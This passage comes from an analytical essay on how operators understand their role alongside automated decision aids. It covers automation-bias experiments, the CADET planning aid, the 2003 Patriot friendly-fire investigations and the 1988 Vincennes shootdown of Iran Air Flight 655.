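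The three generally rose and fell together. Participants with a much better aid contributed little and mostly knew it. The exception was participants who were bad at the task and had a very good aid. They relied on the aid less than they should have and took on more responsibility than was optimal, so they replaced good answers with worse ones.

Here the weakest operators used their authority to overrule the aid too often, though a designer would probably expect them to rely on it the most. Similarly, most of Dzindolet's students refused to let a superior aid answer for them. Neither result shows that anyone misunderstood the formal division of work, since people may know that the final choice is theirs and still overestimate what they bring to it.

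Douer and Meyer asked people only about their own contribution. A commander or an engineer watching the same session might have given a different answer, as the managers at the Israeli dairy did when they judged an operator who had obeyed a false alert. The experiments show that operators can judge their own contribution realistically, but no one in the role of a commander or engineer assessed it.

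### Officers reading a machine's plan

A detection aid gives an answer of a word or two, but a planning aid may produce hundreds of linked tasks, and the operator has to understand them well enough to spot a bad one. *Decision Aids for Adversarial Planning in Military Operations* (Kott, Budd and colleagues, 2016) describes an American planning aid called CADET. It expands a commander's sketch of a course of action into a battle plan of up to 500 actions, with timings, routes, supplies, expected losses and likely enemy reactions.

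The designers presented the result as a synchronisation matrix, a format army staffs already used. Its columns are periods of time and its rows are functions such as manoeuvre, logistics and intelligence. In trials, officers had some difficulty understanding the computer's matrices, even though the format should have been easy for them to read.

Kott and colleagues suggest that a matrix works well as shorthand for one's own thinking but much less well as an account of someone else's. When a staff plans by hand, its members argue about the battle for hours and use the matrix to record what they decided. With CADET, they receive a completed matrix without having had that discussion. To save time, the designers deliberately chose to have the computer generate a complete plan for people to edit afterwards, instead of building it step by step with the planner. Officers therefore reviewed plans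 instead of writing them, although the format was the same.

Another possible explanation is that CADET's matrices were unusually detailed and so large that users had trouble finding their way around them. Designers could fix that by hiding some of the detail, but a reviewer's lack of involvement in the reasoning is harder to fix. Giving officers both short and long matrices from another human staff would have helped separate the two causes.

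CADET's plans seem to have been acceptable. Kott and colleagues took five brigade attack scenarios from army exercises and compared the original staff plans with CADET plans that a retired officer had lightly edited. Nine judges, all serving or recently retired officers, graded the plans without knowing their origin. The researchers disguised some plans by adding spelling mistakes to the computer's and tidying up the humans'. On a scale where 5 meant typical army quality, CADET's plans averaged 4.2 and the staffs' 4.4. A CADET plan took about 0.4 person-hours, compared with an estimated 16 for a human staff.

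The difference in grades was not statistically significant, but the judges made only 36 evaluations and often disagreed widely, so the trial could easily have missed a difference of a whole point. The time saving is better supported, even though the 16-hour figure came from people who had seen similar exercises rather than from records. In a more realistic trial at Fort Leavenworth, a team of eight officers using CADET and other aids finished much faster than an equal-sized team without them and produced plans of similar quality. With only one team on each side, differences between the officers may explain some of this result.

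Even if the plans were good, the reviewers might not have caught a bad one. The retired officer changed no more than 2 or 3 per cent of the entries in about 20 minutes, which could mean that the plans needed little correction or that their faults were hard to see. Nobody planted errors in the plans to find out which. In an experiment by Layton, Smith and McCoy, pilots received a poor route from a planning aid. Dzindolet and colleagues report that many of them explored fewer alternatives than pilots who had received no suggestion.

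When Cummings and colleagues tested missile-planning displays, some users felt that the search algorithm hid too much of the problem. These users may also have struggled to spot a bad match between missile and mission.

### Soldiers and civilians

Most participants in the detection experiments were students, and soldiers may behave differently. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, assumed that soldiers would not behave differently on a simple identification task. They surveyed 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Respondents identified aircraft, received advice from either an algorithm or a human analyst, and could then change their answer.

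People with the least knowledge and experience of AI were slightly inclined to reject the algorithm, while those with a little more tended to rely on it too much. This overreliance levelled off among those with the most. This is a concern for services that plan to give every operator a short introduction to AI, since a little knowledge might be worse than none. But the researchers did not assign people to different levels of knowledge, so other differences between the groups may account for part of the pattern. Respondents were also influenced by whether the survey described their adviser as highly competent.

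Horowitz and Kahn's results also complicate Dzindolet's explanation of over-reliance. Their respondents committed to an answer before seeing the advice, and some still deferred to the algorithm too readily. Seeing the aid's answer first may encourage over-reliance, but does not seem to be necessary for it.

In May 2025, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, repeated the experiment with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 members of the public of similar age and education. The cadets were less prone to automation bias than the public, and their trust in the algorithm better matched its performance.

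West Point teaches all its cadets about AI and how to work with it, and Kahn and colleagues think this may be the reason, though they say they can't prove it. Selection is another possible cause, because the academy chooses its students and fewer than half of the cadets invited to the survey completed it. Timing may also matter. The public answered no later than June 2023, nearly two years before the cadets, and many people became used to chatbots in between. Even if the training is the reason, it covered AI in general, so an operator would not learn from it what the designers of a particular aid expected the operator to check.

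Experienced military users' stated trust in automation does not always predict how they behave. Ranes, Vogl and Atchley (2025), in *The Relationship Between Trust, Control, and Automation Reliance in High-Demand Aviation Tasks*, tested 17 US Army aviators with an average of about 2,200 flight hours. In four trials of about five minutes, each aviator handled four tasks at once and could give any of them to automation that was 70 or 90 per cent reliable. The system also suggested handing tasks over when performance dropped.

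The aviators did not use the more reliable automation more than the less reliable kind, perhaps because five minutes is too short to tell them apart. Their answers to trust questionnaires did not predict how much they used it. But they handed over target tracking and resource management more often than radio communications, and they accepted the system's suggestions more often when their workload was high. Using automation for an extra 10 per cent of the time raised their score by about one point but did not make the work feel easier.

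To find out whether operators understand an aid as its designers do, researchers often ask them how much they trust it. These aviators' answers would have been poor predictors of their behavior. The design of the system probably also affected their behavior, since aviators who handed over a task on their own initiative left it with the automation longer than those who did so after a prompt.

### A language model and four image analysts

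Experiments with language models have barely examined the roles of human and machine. Dantas, Cunha and Dietzsch (2026) built an offline assistant for Brazilian Air Force analysts who identify radars and other electronic equipment in reconnaissance images. The assistant searches the air force's manual and can be used where security rules forbid an internet connection. The designers specified that the model finds and explains passages, while the analyst makes the decision and can trace each conclusion to its source.

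Four analysts and the system took a ten-question test on the manual's technical basics. Three analysts scored 10 and one scored 8, taking between 15 and 42 minutes. The system also scored 8, in 7.1 minutes.

But the system achieved that time by giving only the letter of its chosen answer. When it also wrote the justification that the designers consider essential for checking, it took 20.3 minutes, longer than the fastest analyst. Much of its apparent speed advantage came from omitting that justification. These were small models running on a laptop, and better hardware would reduce the delay.

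The trial compared analysts to the assistant but had no analyst use it, so it can't show whether an analyst would have noticed the assistant's two wrong answers. Dantas and colleagues plan a second phase in which the same analysts write reconnaissance reports with the assistant and then rate their workload, their trust in it and its usefulness. Judging by the American aviators, it would be worth recording what the analysts check as well as what they say about trust.

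### From the laboratory to a crew

In nearly all of these experiments, the experimenter took the designer's place, choosing the aid's error rate, writing the instructions and often explaining them to the operator a few minutes before the task began. A crew in service learns about the aid from manuals and instructors, perhaps years after the designers made their assumptions, and nobody may know how often the aid will be wrong against a new enemy. Laboratory studies therefore leave out most of the stages at which a designer's meaning can be lost. Some of Skitka's students still misunderstood their job, which suggests that the problem is at least as common in service, although real crews also have months to learn and colleagues to ask.

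The participants had little at stake, since they worked for course credit, cafeteria coupons or, at West Point, bonus points worth 0.1 per cent of a course. It isn't clear whether higher stakes would make them rely on the aid more or less. An operator might check more carefully for fear of killing an ally, or obey the aid at once for fear of an incoming missile.

Training was also short. Skitka's students had two five-minute practice runs, and the aviators practised until they were competent, then worked with the automation for about 20 minutes in total. Nobody had time to develop habits or discover the aid's weaknesses and work around them. Failures were also more frequent than in real use. Students with the aid in Skitka's first study met twelve in a little over an hour, whereas an air-defence crew might work for months before meeting one.

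## Investigations of the Patriot friendly-fire incidents

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American crews of the Patriot air-defence missile system shot down two allied aircraft, killing three airmen. British and American military investigators, a Pentagon advisory panel and a team of Army psychologists studied the incidents. Their findings cover the long gap between a designer's decision and an operator's, which laboratory experiments leave out. In Patriot's case the gap was about twenty years, during which the Army changed its mind about the operators' role.

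### A mode borrowed from Safeguard

Patriot has two engagement modes, which the Army calls semi-automatic (management by consent) and automatic (management by exception). Much of what is known about how the Army used them comes from John Hawley, the Army Research Laboratory psychologist who co-wrote the 2005 primer on air-defence command. In *Patriot Wars*, Hawley (2017) recalls an engineer at the prime contractor telling him that the logic of the automatic mode came from Safeguard, the first operational American system for shooting down ballistic missiles.

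The United States briefly deployed Safeguard in the 1970s to intercept the first missiles of a nuclear war at the edge of space. The computer controlled most of the engagement once a person authorized it. That was reasonable for a war in which commanders would have accepted almost any risk of error. Patriot operates in lower, more crowded airspace, where software is much more likely to misclassify an object.

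Some in the Army wanted automatic to be Patriot's normal mode. Hawley worked on studies in the late 1970s and early 1980s that argued against this for conventional air threats because the engagement logic was "brittle", meaning unreliable in unusual or ambiguous situations. When Patriot entered service in January 1984, the Army told crews not to use automatic mode. The designers had included it because it was available and some Cold War emergency might call for it.

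Beginning in 1988, the Army upgraded Patriot to engage short-range ballistic missiles, and crews used it against Iraqi Scuds in the 1991 Gulf War. Scuds arrived too fast for a person to work through each step of an engagement, so crews switched to automatic mode. Hawley mentions anecdotal reports of near misses with friendly aircraft, but crews shot none down, and the Army emerged from the war with great confidence in the mode. In 1992, he warned the people developing the system and its training to expect serious problems, and wrote the first version of his primer to make the case, but without success. Meanwhile, the Army staffed Patriot with less experienced crews and gave them less training.

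Hawley's account calls for some caution because he was part of the argument at the time and lost it. But the advisory panel that later reviewed Patriot also described its 2003 operating protocol as largely automatic. The switch and the two modes were the same as in 1984, but crews who had once been told not to use automatic mode were now generally expected to trust it.

### A hundred hours at Dhahran

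Patriot's worst failure in 1991 came directly from a wrong belief about what crews did, though it did not involve friendly fire. On 25 February a Scud hit an Army barracks at Dhahran in Saudi Arabia and killed 28 Americans. The Patriot battery defending the nearby air base never engaged it. GAO's *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992), a report by Congress's auditors, explains why.

To follow a missile, Patriot's computer predicted where it would be at the next radar pulse and processed only signals from that area, known as the range gate. The prediction needed the time. The computer's clock counted tenths of a second as whole numbers, and converting the count for the calculation lost a little precision, because the computer's registers held only 24 bits. The error grew for as long as the computer ran without a restart:

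| Hours since restart | Error in time (seconds) | Shift in range gate (metres) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0034 | 7 |
| 8 | 0.0275 | 55 |
| 20 | 0.0687 | 137 |
| 100 | 0.3433 | 687 |

After about 20 hours of continuous operation, an incoming missile fell outside the range gate and the radar could not track it. The battery at Dhahran had been running for more than 100 hours.

The original designers had planned for a war in Europe, where a battery would move often to avoid detection and operate for only a few hours in one place. In Saudi Arabia the batteries stayed in place and ran continuously. On 11 February the Patriot Project Office, the Army office that maintained the software, received Israeli data showing that the gate had shifted by 20 per cent after eight hours. Its officials knew that tracking failed at 50 per cent. Because the shift was proportional to time, they could have calculated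 that tracking would fail after 20 hours, but they did not. They thought the Israelis were unusual and that other crews didn't run the system for eight hours at a stretch.

The Army released a software correction on 16 February. Five days later, it warned users that "very long run times" could cause a problem, without saying how long that was. The new software reached Dhahran on 26 February, the day after the attack. Restarting the computer, which takes 60 to 90 seconds, would have cleared the error.

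The officials told the auditors that they had presumed nobody would run a battery long enough to lose a target, and the crew ran it as though the length of time didn't matter. Because of this misunderstanding, the battery had no chance to fire at the Scud. A crew that had known the limit could have restarted the computer and tracked the Scud, but it is much less certain that the battery would have hit it and prevented the 28 deaths. *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown*, a republished news story from NBC News Clone, reports that GAO later credited Patriots with intercepting no more than four of 47 Scuds in that war.

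*Machine Failing*, a 2024 article on software and military accidents, attributes the incidents to a disconnect between Army users and the contractors who wrote the code. That is only part of the explanation, since the officials who misjudged the crews belonged to the Army. Those officials also had very little information about how the system behaved in use. American commanders had refused to attach data recorders to their Patriots because they feared causing a shutdown, so the best measurements came from another country's army.

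### A Tornado over Kuwait

Late on 22 March 2003, a Royal Air Force Tornado was returning to its base in Kuwait as the second of a pair. Ground crew had checked its encrypted identification friend or foe (IFF) system, called Mode 4, before the engines started, and the navigator checked the switches in flight. But the system was probably not working. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), which summarises the British inquiry, reports no firm evidence that the aircraft answered any IFF query during the mission. The most likely cause was a power failure that gave the crew no warning.

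The Patriot battery below was watching for ballistic missiles. Its communications equipment was still in transit from the United States, so it could reach battalion headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery and had no data link showing what other units were tracking. Its Mode 4 interrogator worked, but the battery had not loaded the codes for Mode 1, a simpler unencrypted signal that all coalition aircraft were using.

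As the Tornado began its descent, its flight profile met the computer's criteria for an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on a radar's transmissions. The operators saw the symbol for such a missile coming straight at them. They queried it by IFF and got no reply. They had about a minute to decide, and the rules of engagement allowed them to fire in self-defence. They launched a Patriot missile, which killed both men in the Tornado.

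The British board listed eight contributory factors without ranking them. One was the classification criteria, which were very broad because they covered the many anti-radiation missiles in use around the world. The board thought they should have been much narrower and based on what Iraq was known to have. Another factor was the Army's training, which taught crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. The training concentrated on recognising generic threats and included little on spotting false alarms.

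Broad criteria make sense if someone will filter the results later, as the alarm models show. The British summary does not record whether the engineers expected the crew to do this, so their assumption has to be inferred from the settings they chose. The crew took the symbol to mean that a missile was coming, but the software had established only that a silent object was flying somewhat like one.

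It is harder to say whether the crew's trust in the symbol changed the outcome. The board thought that if the crew had delayed, the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its path changed. A crew that knew how loose the criteria were might have waited. But the crew thought a missile was aimed at them, and if they had been right, waiting could have killed them. Even if the crew's beliefs had been the same, a Mode 4 reply would have prevented the engagement, and narrower criteria might have. The board also thought that a fuller picture from battalion headquarters would have made the crew more likely to recognise a friendly aircraft with a broken IFF set. The crew's trust in the symbol was probably one of several weaknesses that contributed to the engagement.

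The operators had also kept to the role their service gave them. *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (American Forces Press Service, 2004) reports that US Central Command, which ran the war, found no negligence and concluded that they had fired in "perceived self-defense" and within the rules.

The accounts do not settle which engagement mode the battery was in. FlightGlobal (2004) wrote that it was in "autonomous mode", but in the British summary "autonomous" means that the battery was working without its normal link to battalion. According to the same summary, the crew launched the missile after taking a minute to decide, which suggests semi-automatic mode. But the wording also fits automatic mode, in which the crew decides whether to intervene. Hawley traces both shootdowns to the Army's reliance on automatic mode, and his account of what units did next implies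 that they had been using it. The mode matters for judging the operators, because they approved a bad shot if the battery was in semi-automatic mode and failed to stop one if it was in automatic mode.

### "Bring your launchers to ready"

After a Patriot battery shot down the Tornado, commanders wanted another check before launching any missile. They had their units keep the launchers on standby rather than change the engagement mode, because the batteries still had to defend against ballistic missiles. The software could continue to classify tracks and select targets in automatic mode, but it could not fire until someone returned a launcher to ready.

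The new rule put a human decision back into the process, but in an odd place. A launcher's status had previously been a matter of preparation. Now it was the only thing preventing a launch once the software had classified a track as hostile, so anyone who then brought a launcher to ready was in effect approving the shot.

On 2 April two US Navy F/A-18s were flying back to their carrier past Karbala in central Iraq. The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) gives Central Command's version of what the Patriot units did, and Hawley supplies the order. Put together, the events ran as follows:

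1. A Patriot battery identified a track as an incoming Iraqi missile and reported it to the battalion's command centre.
2. The command centre also designated the track as a missile.
3. Seconds later a second battery, closer to the front, picked it up and concluded that the missile was heading for it and the troops it was defending.
4. The tactical director at the command centre ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready."
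5. The batteries were in automatic mode for ballistic missiles. As soon as a launcher was ready, the system engaged, and two missiles flew.
6. The missiles destroyed one of the F/A-18s and killed its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White.

Hawley believes that the director only wanted to prepare. Either he did not know that the batteries were in automatic mode, or he forgot in the rush what that would do to his order. *A System Theoretic Safety Analysis of Friendly Fire Prevention* (McCarthy, 2013), an MIT thesis on the Tornado incident, uses the engineer Nancy Leveson's theory that most accidents happen because a controller's model of a process doesn't match the process. The order to the launchers fits this theory almost perfectly, and better than the Tornado incident does.

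According to the passages of Central Command's summary that NBC News Clone quotes, however, the staff "had to quickly launch a countermissile", so they ordered the battery to "launch status" and broke the proper procedures for obtaining that status. The Washington Post reported this as an order to launch two missiles. Its version implies that a person ordered the shot, which conflicts with Hawley's account, which suggests that nobody meant to fire.

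The answer to the fourth question, whether the misunderstanding changed the outcome, depends on what the director intended. If he meant only to get ready, a correct understanding of the mode would have prevented that order and perhaps gained enough time for somebody to notice the error. If he already meant to fire, the misunderstanding made very little difference, since he would have approved the engagement a few seconds later. He had grounds to approve it, because two batteries and his own centre had all reported the same missile, and Central Command found that each unit's report made the others more confident.

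That confidence may have rested on a single error. In *Patriot Wars*, Hawley attributes the track to electromagnetic interference between radars. *Machine Failing* explains that Patriot radars working close together and following the same aircraft could produce false missile trajectories, or "ghost tracks". If that is what happened, the stations did not independently confirm the track, because the second battery's radar may have helped create it. This is the problem of overlapping errors described in the formal models, and a crew could not have detected it from the screen.

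The sources differ on what the track was. *Not by widgets alone* (2011), also by Hawley and published in Armed Forces Journal, describes the aircraft itself as misclassified, as does Central Command. In Hawley's later account, the track was of a ballistic missile that did not exist, and the crew may never have known they had engaged an aircraft. The interceptor, a newer type with its own seeker, searched for the missile and found the F/A-18. The two accounts are compatible if the radars were following the aircraft when they produced the false track.

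The designers had no direct part in this misunderstanding. Operators in the field had devised the use of standby as a safety measure, but the software didn't treat it as one. The practice worked only as long as everybody in the chain remembered what "ready" now meant, though it was sensible to want such a safeguard. Hawley says an Army board recommended reprimanding the director for not aborting the missiles in flight, a recommendation Hawley attributes to hindsight. Central Command said in December 2004 that no disciplinary action was warranted.

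### Eleven engagements or twelve

Sources give different totals for the war because they count different things. Hawley's 2011 article counts 11 engagements by American Patriot units, nine against ballistic missiles and two against allied aircraft. *Machine Failing* counts 12 engagements and three friendly-fire incidents. In the third incident, an American F-16 pilot fired at a Patriot battery, damaging its radar but hurting nobody. The Defense Science Board (2005), the Pentagon's advisory panel, also counts three friendly-fire incidents, but it lists nine ballistic-missile engagements. It judged eight of those successful and the ninth probably successful. The U.S. Army's *Army Announces Patriot Missile System's Performance In Operation Iraqi Freedom* claims that all nine were successful.

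The friendly-fire share is therefore 2 in 11 or 3 in 12, and the first is the better measure of how often Patriot crews fired at friendly aircraft by mistake. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties in the same period, which the board put at some 4,000 friendly flights for each enemy missile. Two wrong engagements in that many sorties is an error rate of about 1 in 20,000, which an engineer could fairly call excellent. But operators need the 2-in-11 figure, the share of engaged tracks that were friendly, because they have to judge tracks that the software has already classified as hostile.

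The record was worse for anti-radiation missiles. All nine correct engagements were against ballistic missiles, so the only supposed anti-radiation missile that American crews engaged during the war was the Tornado. One case is too few to establish an error rate, but the trust crews had developed in the system against Scuds gave them no grounds for trusting this kind of alert.

### Undisciplined automation

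In 2004 Major General Michael Vane, who commanded the Army's air-defence centre at Fort Bliss, asked the Army Research Laboratory how to keep crews vigilant through what he called "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Hawley's team spent that summer and autumn reading documents, interviewing people and watching crews train.

The team gave two main causes. The first was "undisciplined automation", which is very close to what Parasuraman and Riley had called abuse, meaning automation without due regard for the operators. Patriot's designers had automated whatever they could and left the operators to watch the engagement process and override it when it was wrong. Nobody had turned these residual functions into a job or prepared crews to do them.

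Automatic mode also gave operators few places to intervene, which Hawley calls "decision leverage points". His main criticism of the mode is that it was mostly all or nothing. An operator could let the engagement logic run or halt an engagement, but could do little to adjust the logic as the situation changed. In these terms, putting launchers on standby was a leverage point that the crew created, but a poor one, because it controlled the launchers without affecting target identification.

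The second cause was misuse by crews, who ceded control to the software. The team traced the crews' mistakes to decisions that concept developers, software engineers, testers, trainers and commanders had made years earlier, and found that the crews had done what the Army trained and encouraged them to do. *Training for Effective Human Supervisory Control of Air and Missile Defense Systems* (Hawley, Mares and Giammanco, 2006) reports that the Army's own board of inquiry criticised the training for "rote drills" and thought the system too lethal for crews with so little preparation.

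Hawley had written down the substance of this diagnosis eleven years before the incidents, which gives it an advantage over most accident analysis. A senior warrant officer on the Army's investigation told him the 1992 paper had predicted everything. This is still not a test of the diagnosis, because the same crews, with the same training and trust in the software, also engaged nine real missiles, and a more sceptical crew might have let one through. Hawley claims only that specialists like him can predict the kinds of error a design will produce, and says they are very poor at predicting how many errors will occur or when.

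Hawley's account also does not fit neatly with the idea of a mismatch. The contractor, the Army and the crews all trusted the software and do not seem to have disagreed much about it. They also shared a mistaken understanding of the operator's role. Hawley describes officials, developers and users asserting that Patriot met the Pentagon's requirement for "positive human control", which nobody had clearly defined and which in practice could mean little more than a person sitting at the console.

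### What the Defense Science Board found

The Defense Science Board put less weight on the crews. It considered Patriot's missile defence a substantial success and warned that there was often too little data to establish exactly what had gone wrong in the friendly-fire incidents. It named three shortfalls. First, Mode 4 IFF had performed very poorly, as it had in many exercises, and the board was puzzled that nobody had fixed it. Second, the air-defence units did not share a common picture, so a battery could be "very much alone". Third, Patriot's operating philosophy, displays and software suited heavy missile attacks but were poorly suited to a sky full of friendly aircraft.

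Only the third of these concerns role allocation. The first two would have endangered aircraft even if every crew had understood its job perfectly. The board estimated that, with tens of thousands of sorties and about 60 Patriot units, there were millions of occasions on which a unit might have observed a friendly aircraft. Over that many occasions, even a very rare failure can be expected to occur.

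On the third, the board agreed with Hawley's team. It wanted operators to have more oversight and control of the system's major actions, and said this would need new software, displays and training. In an unclassified extract from its full report, quoted by Hawley and colleagues, the board asked for exercises with "unbriefed surprises". Hawley and colleagues add that inserting the events of 2003 into a scenario would not be enough, since the next war's anomalies will be different.

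### What the Army changed afterwards

The first change came after Patriot shot down the F/A-18. The Air Force, which had operational control of Patriot units, barred them from engaging any target without its specific permission, even in self-defence. This took Patriot out of the war. Hawley points out that there is often no time to get permission to fire at a ballistic missile. Luckily, no more ballistic missiles came. The Air Force still held the authority to approve engagements in 2017.

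In December 2004 the Army also announced equipment changes, including satellite radios to connect battalion command centres with higher headquarters and better software for identifying objects and matching tracks. It replaced the standby rule with a control called Weapon Safe, which prevents the system from engaging a track until an operator explicitly consents. Crews had tried to do the same by keeping launchers on standby, but that made "ready" an order to fire. Weapon Safe is a rare case of designers learning from operators' improvisation. It lowered the system from level 6 to level 5 on the ten-level scale of automation.

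Training changed less. Instructors now teach crews that the system can be wrong, show them incidents like those of 2003, and explain how to question its classification of a track. But Hawley wrote in 2017 that courses were not substantially longer. His team had demonstrated a different kind of training, in which experts coached crews through difficult cases, and reported good results. Units were able to acquire the extra training equipment, but there was little follow-up on the coaching. The Army also moved people on too quickly. Hawley and colleagues cite an estimate by Norman that a novice needs at least 5,000 hours of practice, about two years of full-time work, to reach the lowest level of expertise in any complex skill.

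The best evidence on whether the changes worked comes from tests of later Patriot software. Hawley reports that errors like those of 2003 still occurred during these tests, particularly when events departed from the script and operators faced situations they had not trained for. He gives no numbers, so we cannot tell whether such errors had become rarer.

### Whether anyone could have done the job

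Hawley thinks people are very poor at supervising automation over long periods, and that expecting them to do it reliably is in many respects unreasonable. After 35 years with Patriot, he was no longer sure what an adequately trained supervisor would be. If he is right, people can understand their role and still be unable to perform it reliably, so Patriot could have shot down friendly aircraft even if the Army had explained the operators' role to them perfectly.

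The two shootdowns are not very good evidence that bored people stop paying attention. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado noticed the symbol, queried it and acted within a minute. On 2 April, three separate stations picked up the track within seconds of each other. The operators were alert in both cases, but they had no independent way to tell that the software was wrong. The crew in the Tornado incident lacked one largely because their equipment had not arrived.

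Hawley's subtler version of the argument fits better. He makes the same point as Fitts and colleagues did in 1951, that a person who has not been following events cannot sensibly take over, and a Patriot operator may have one minute to catch up. Hawley and colleagues call this a Catch-22 because designers automate a task they think the machine does better than a person, then rely on the person to know when the machine is wrong. Students in Skitka's study often failed at a much easier version of this task, even with gauges that were always right.

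Designers and operators need to be right, not just agree, that the operator will catch the machine's mistakes, and the designers are in a position to check this before anyone depends on it. Weapon Safe helps because a crew that is distracted or unsure no longer fires by default, so less depends on the operator's attention. But Hawley accepts that a large salvo of ballistic missiles, the kind of attack for which Patriot was given an automatic mode, would overwhelm operators who had to approve every shot. Against such a salvo, a crew would have to switch back to automatic.

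## Investigations of two shootdowns by Aegis warships

Aegis is the US Navy's system for tracking aircraft and missiles and guiding a ship's missiles against them. In 1988 the Aegis cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, and in 2024 another, USS Gettysburg, shot down an American fighter. Both times the captain decided to fire, so an automatic engagement mode like Patriot's cannot explain either mistake.

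### Who does what in a combat information center

A warship's crew fights from its combat information center, a room of consoles and large screens. The Aegis radar, SPY-1, finds and follows objects without the crew's help. Computers open a track for each object, attach IFF replies to it and send it to other ships by data link. The crew can load standing rules, which the Navy calls doctrine, and the computer automatically applies them to tracks that meet their conditions.

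People do most of the judging. Fogarty (1988), in *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655*, describes the watch on Vincennes, where the main air-defence jobs were these:

| Who | Job |
|---|---|
| Identification supervisor | Queries aircraft by IFF, checks airline schedules and reports what each aircraft is |
| Tactical information coordinator | Maintains the picture of tracks and reports changes |
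| Anti-air warfare coordinator | Runs the ship's own air defence |
| Force anti-air warfare coordinator | Advises the captain on air threats and recommends whether to fire |
| Captain | Decides whether to fire and turns the firing key |

The captain and his senior officers watched four screens, each 42 inches square, that showed a track's position, course, speed and label, but not its altitude. Altitude appeared only as a number on a small readout at each console, for whichever track the operator had selected. Captain Will Rogers did not normally use his own readout, because he thought his operators were better trained to read one, so he relied on others to tell him an aircraft's altitude.

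### Seven minutes over the Strait of Hormuz

On 3 July 1988, the Vincennes was in a gun battle with Iranian small boats when Iran Air Flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas for Dubai. Fighters used the same airport, the flight was 27 minutes late, and its route led towards the ship. An operator marked the aircraft "unknown – assumed enemy" as it crossed the coast.

About three minutes after takeoff, the identification supervisor announced a possible F-14 fighter, and another operator typed that label beside the track on the large screen. One officer jumped up and said it might be a commercial aircraft, and Rogers raised a hand to show he had heard. The crew sent repeated radio warnings and got no answer. When the aircraft was less than 15 nautical miles away, the tactical information coordinator began reporting that it was descending. Twenty to 30 seconds later, Rogers decided to fire. Two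 missiles destroyed the airliner, killing all 290 people on board.

The airliner had been climbing since takeoff, and Aegis had recorded the climb correctly. Investigators compared the ship's data tapes with what the operators remembered:

| Distance from ship (nautical miles) | Altitude held by Aegis (feet) | Altitudes that operators recalled (feet) |
|---|---|---|
| 22 | 9,200 | 10,300 |
| 15 | 11,000 | 11,000 and 7,700 |
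| 10 | 12,950 | 10,000 and 7,800 |

The crew's own radio warnings also contradicted the reports of a descent. The operators who issued the warnings had read out altitudes of 4,000, 7,000 and then 10,000 feet as the aircraft approached.

Some of the recollections are probably of moments after the launch. The investigators matched one man's memory of 7,800 feet to a moment 33 seconds after the first missile struck, when the airliner was falling through that height. The mistaken account reached the public before the tapes corrected it. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate*, Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, initially said that the plane had been diving, at between 7,000 and 9,000 feet.

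### What Aegis identified and what the crew identified

*Machine Failing* lists target classification among the functions that Aegis automated. Aegis may classify some tracks automatically under some loaded rules, but people classified Flight 655. In Fogarty's timeline, they entered both "unknown – assumed enemy" and "F-14". The radar operators could not tell how big an aircraft was. Crowe wrote in his endorsement of the investigation that Aegis "was never advertised as being capable of identifying the type of aircraft".

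The F-14 label came from an IFF reply. Aegis queried the airliner automatically and received only Mode III replies, which both civilian and military aircraft give. But the identification supervisor also had a separate control box that picked up replies from one area at a time, called a range gate. It was like the range gate in Patriot's software, except that the supervisor had to move it by hand. The supervisor selected the airliner as it left Bandar Abbas and kept it selected for almost 90 seconds, but the gate stayed near the airfield as the airliner flew on.

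A Mode II reply then appeared on his box with the code 1100, which American intelligence had linked to Iranian F-14s. The investigators thought a military aircraft on the ground had probably sent the reply, since the weather that day carried radio signals unusually far.

The designers had left it to the operator to move the gate, but he read the reply as though the gate had moved automatically. He may never have learned how the gate worked, or he may have forgotten during a gun battle. Fogarty recommended a review of how the Navy trained IFF operators and a setting that would make the gate follow the selected track, which together covered both possibilities.

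The label also misled Rear Admiral Anthony Less, who commanded the task force from a flagship in Bahrain. He agreed to the engagement on condition that Vincennes warned the aircraft first. Fogarty lists confidence in Aegis among Less's reasons, but a sailor, not Aegis, had made the identification, by reading a box that the computer did not always match to its tracks. Less had no live data link to check it.

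### An altitude without a direction

Matt Jaffe, a systems engineer, worked on Aegis in the mid-1970s at RCA, the company that built it. He had served in the Vietnam War on ships with forerunners of the system. He wanted the display to show how fast an aircraft was climbing or descending. His superiors rejected the idea, and Jaffe told *Machine Failing* that he ended up "literally screaming" at his boss. Without the indicator, operators in combat had to compare altitudes from different moments in their heads, on scratch pads or with a calculator.

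To tell that the aircraft was climbing, an operator on Vincennes needed to remember that it had been at 11,000 feet at 15 miles and notice that it was above 12,000 feet at 12 miles, about half a minute later. That comparison is easier at a desk than in combat. The same readout showed the aircraft's range, which was falling. Fogarty thought the tactical information coordinator might have confused the two numbers, or might have called out ranges that others took for altitudes. An upward arrow showing the climb would have been harder to misread.

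General George Crist, who headed US Central Command, was unsympathetic. He thought the force anti-air warfare coordinator, who passed the reports to Rogers, could have exposed the mistake with a quick look at his own readout. But a quick look shows an aircraft's altitude, not whether it is climbing or descending. A reading of 12,000 feet contradicts a report of descent only if the reader remembers an earlier, lower figure. The coordinator did remember one, of 9,800 feet, so a quick look would probably have been enough for him.

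He did not look at his console, however, so an indicator there would not have helped him. It would have been more useful on the large screens, which he and Rogers were already watching. After visiting an Aegis mock-up, Crowe recommended that the Navy consider displaying "ascending" or "descending" beside the track on those screens. Jaffe had asked for something very similar more than a decade earlier.

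### One aircraft, two track numbers

A disputed explanation for the reports that the airliner was descending is that its track number changed. The airliner started as track 4474 on Vincennes and later became track 4131. *Machine Failing* summarises a reconstruction by Captain Kristen Ann Dotterway, who gathered evidence that Aegis made the change automatically, adopting a number that the frigate USS Sides had given the same aircraft. The old number then went to an American aircraft landing on a carrier in the Gulf of Oman. If someone on Vincennes looked up 4474, thinking it was still the airliner, the computer would have shown the American aircraft, which was descending.

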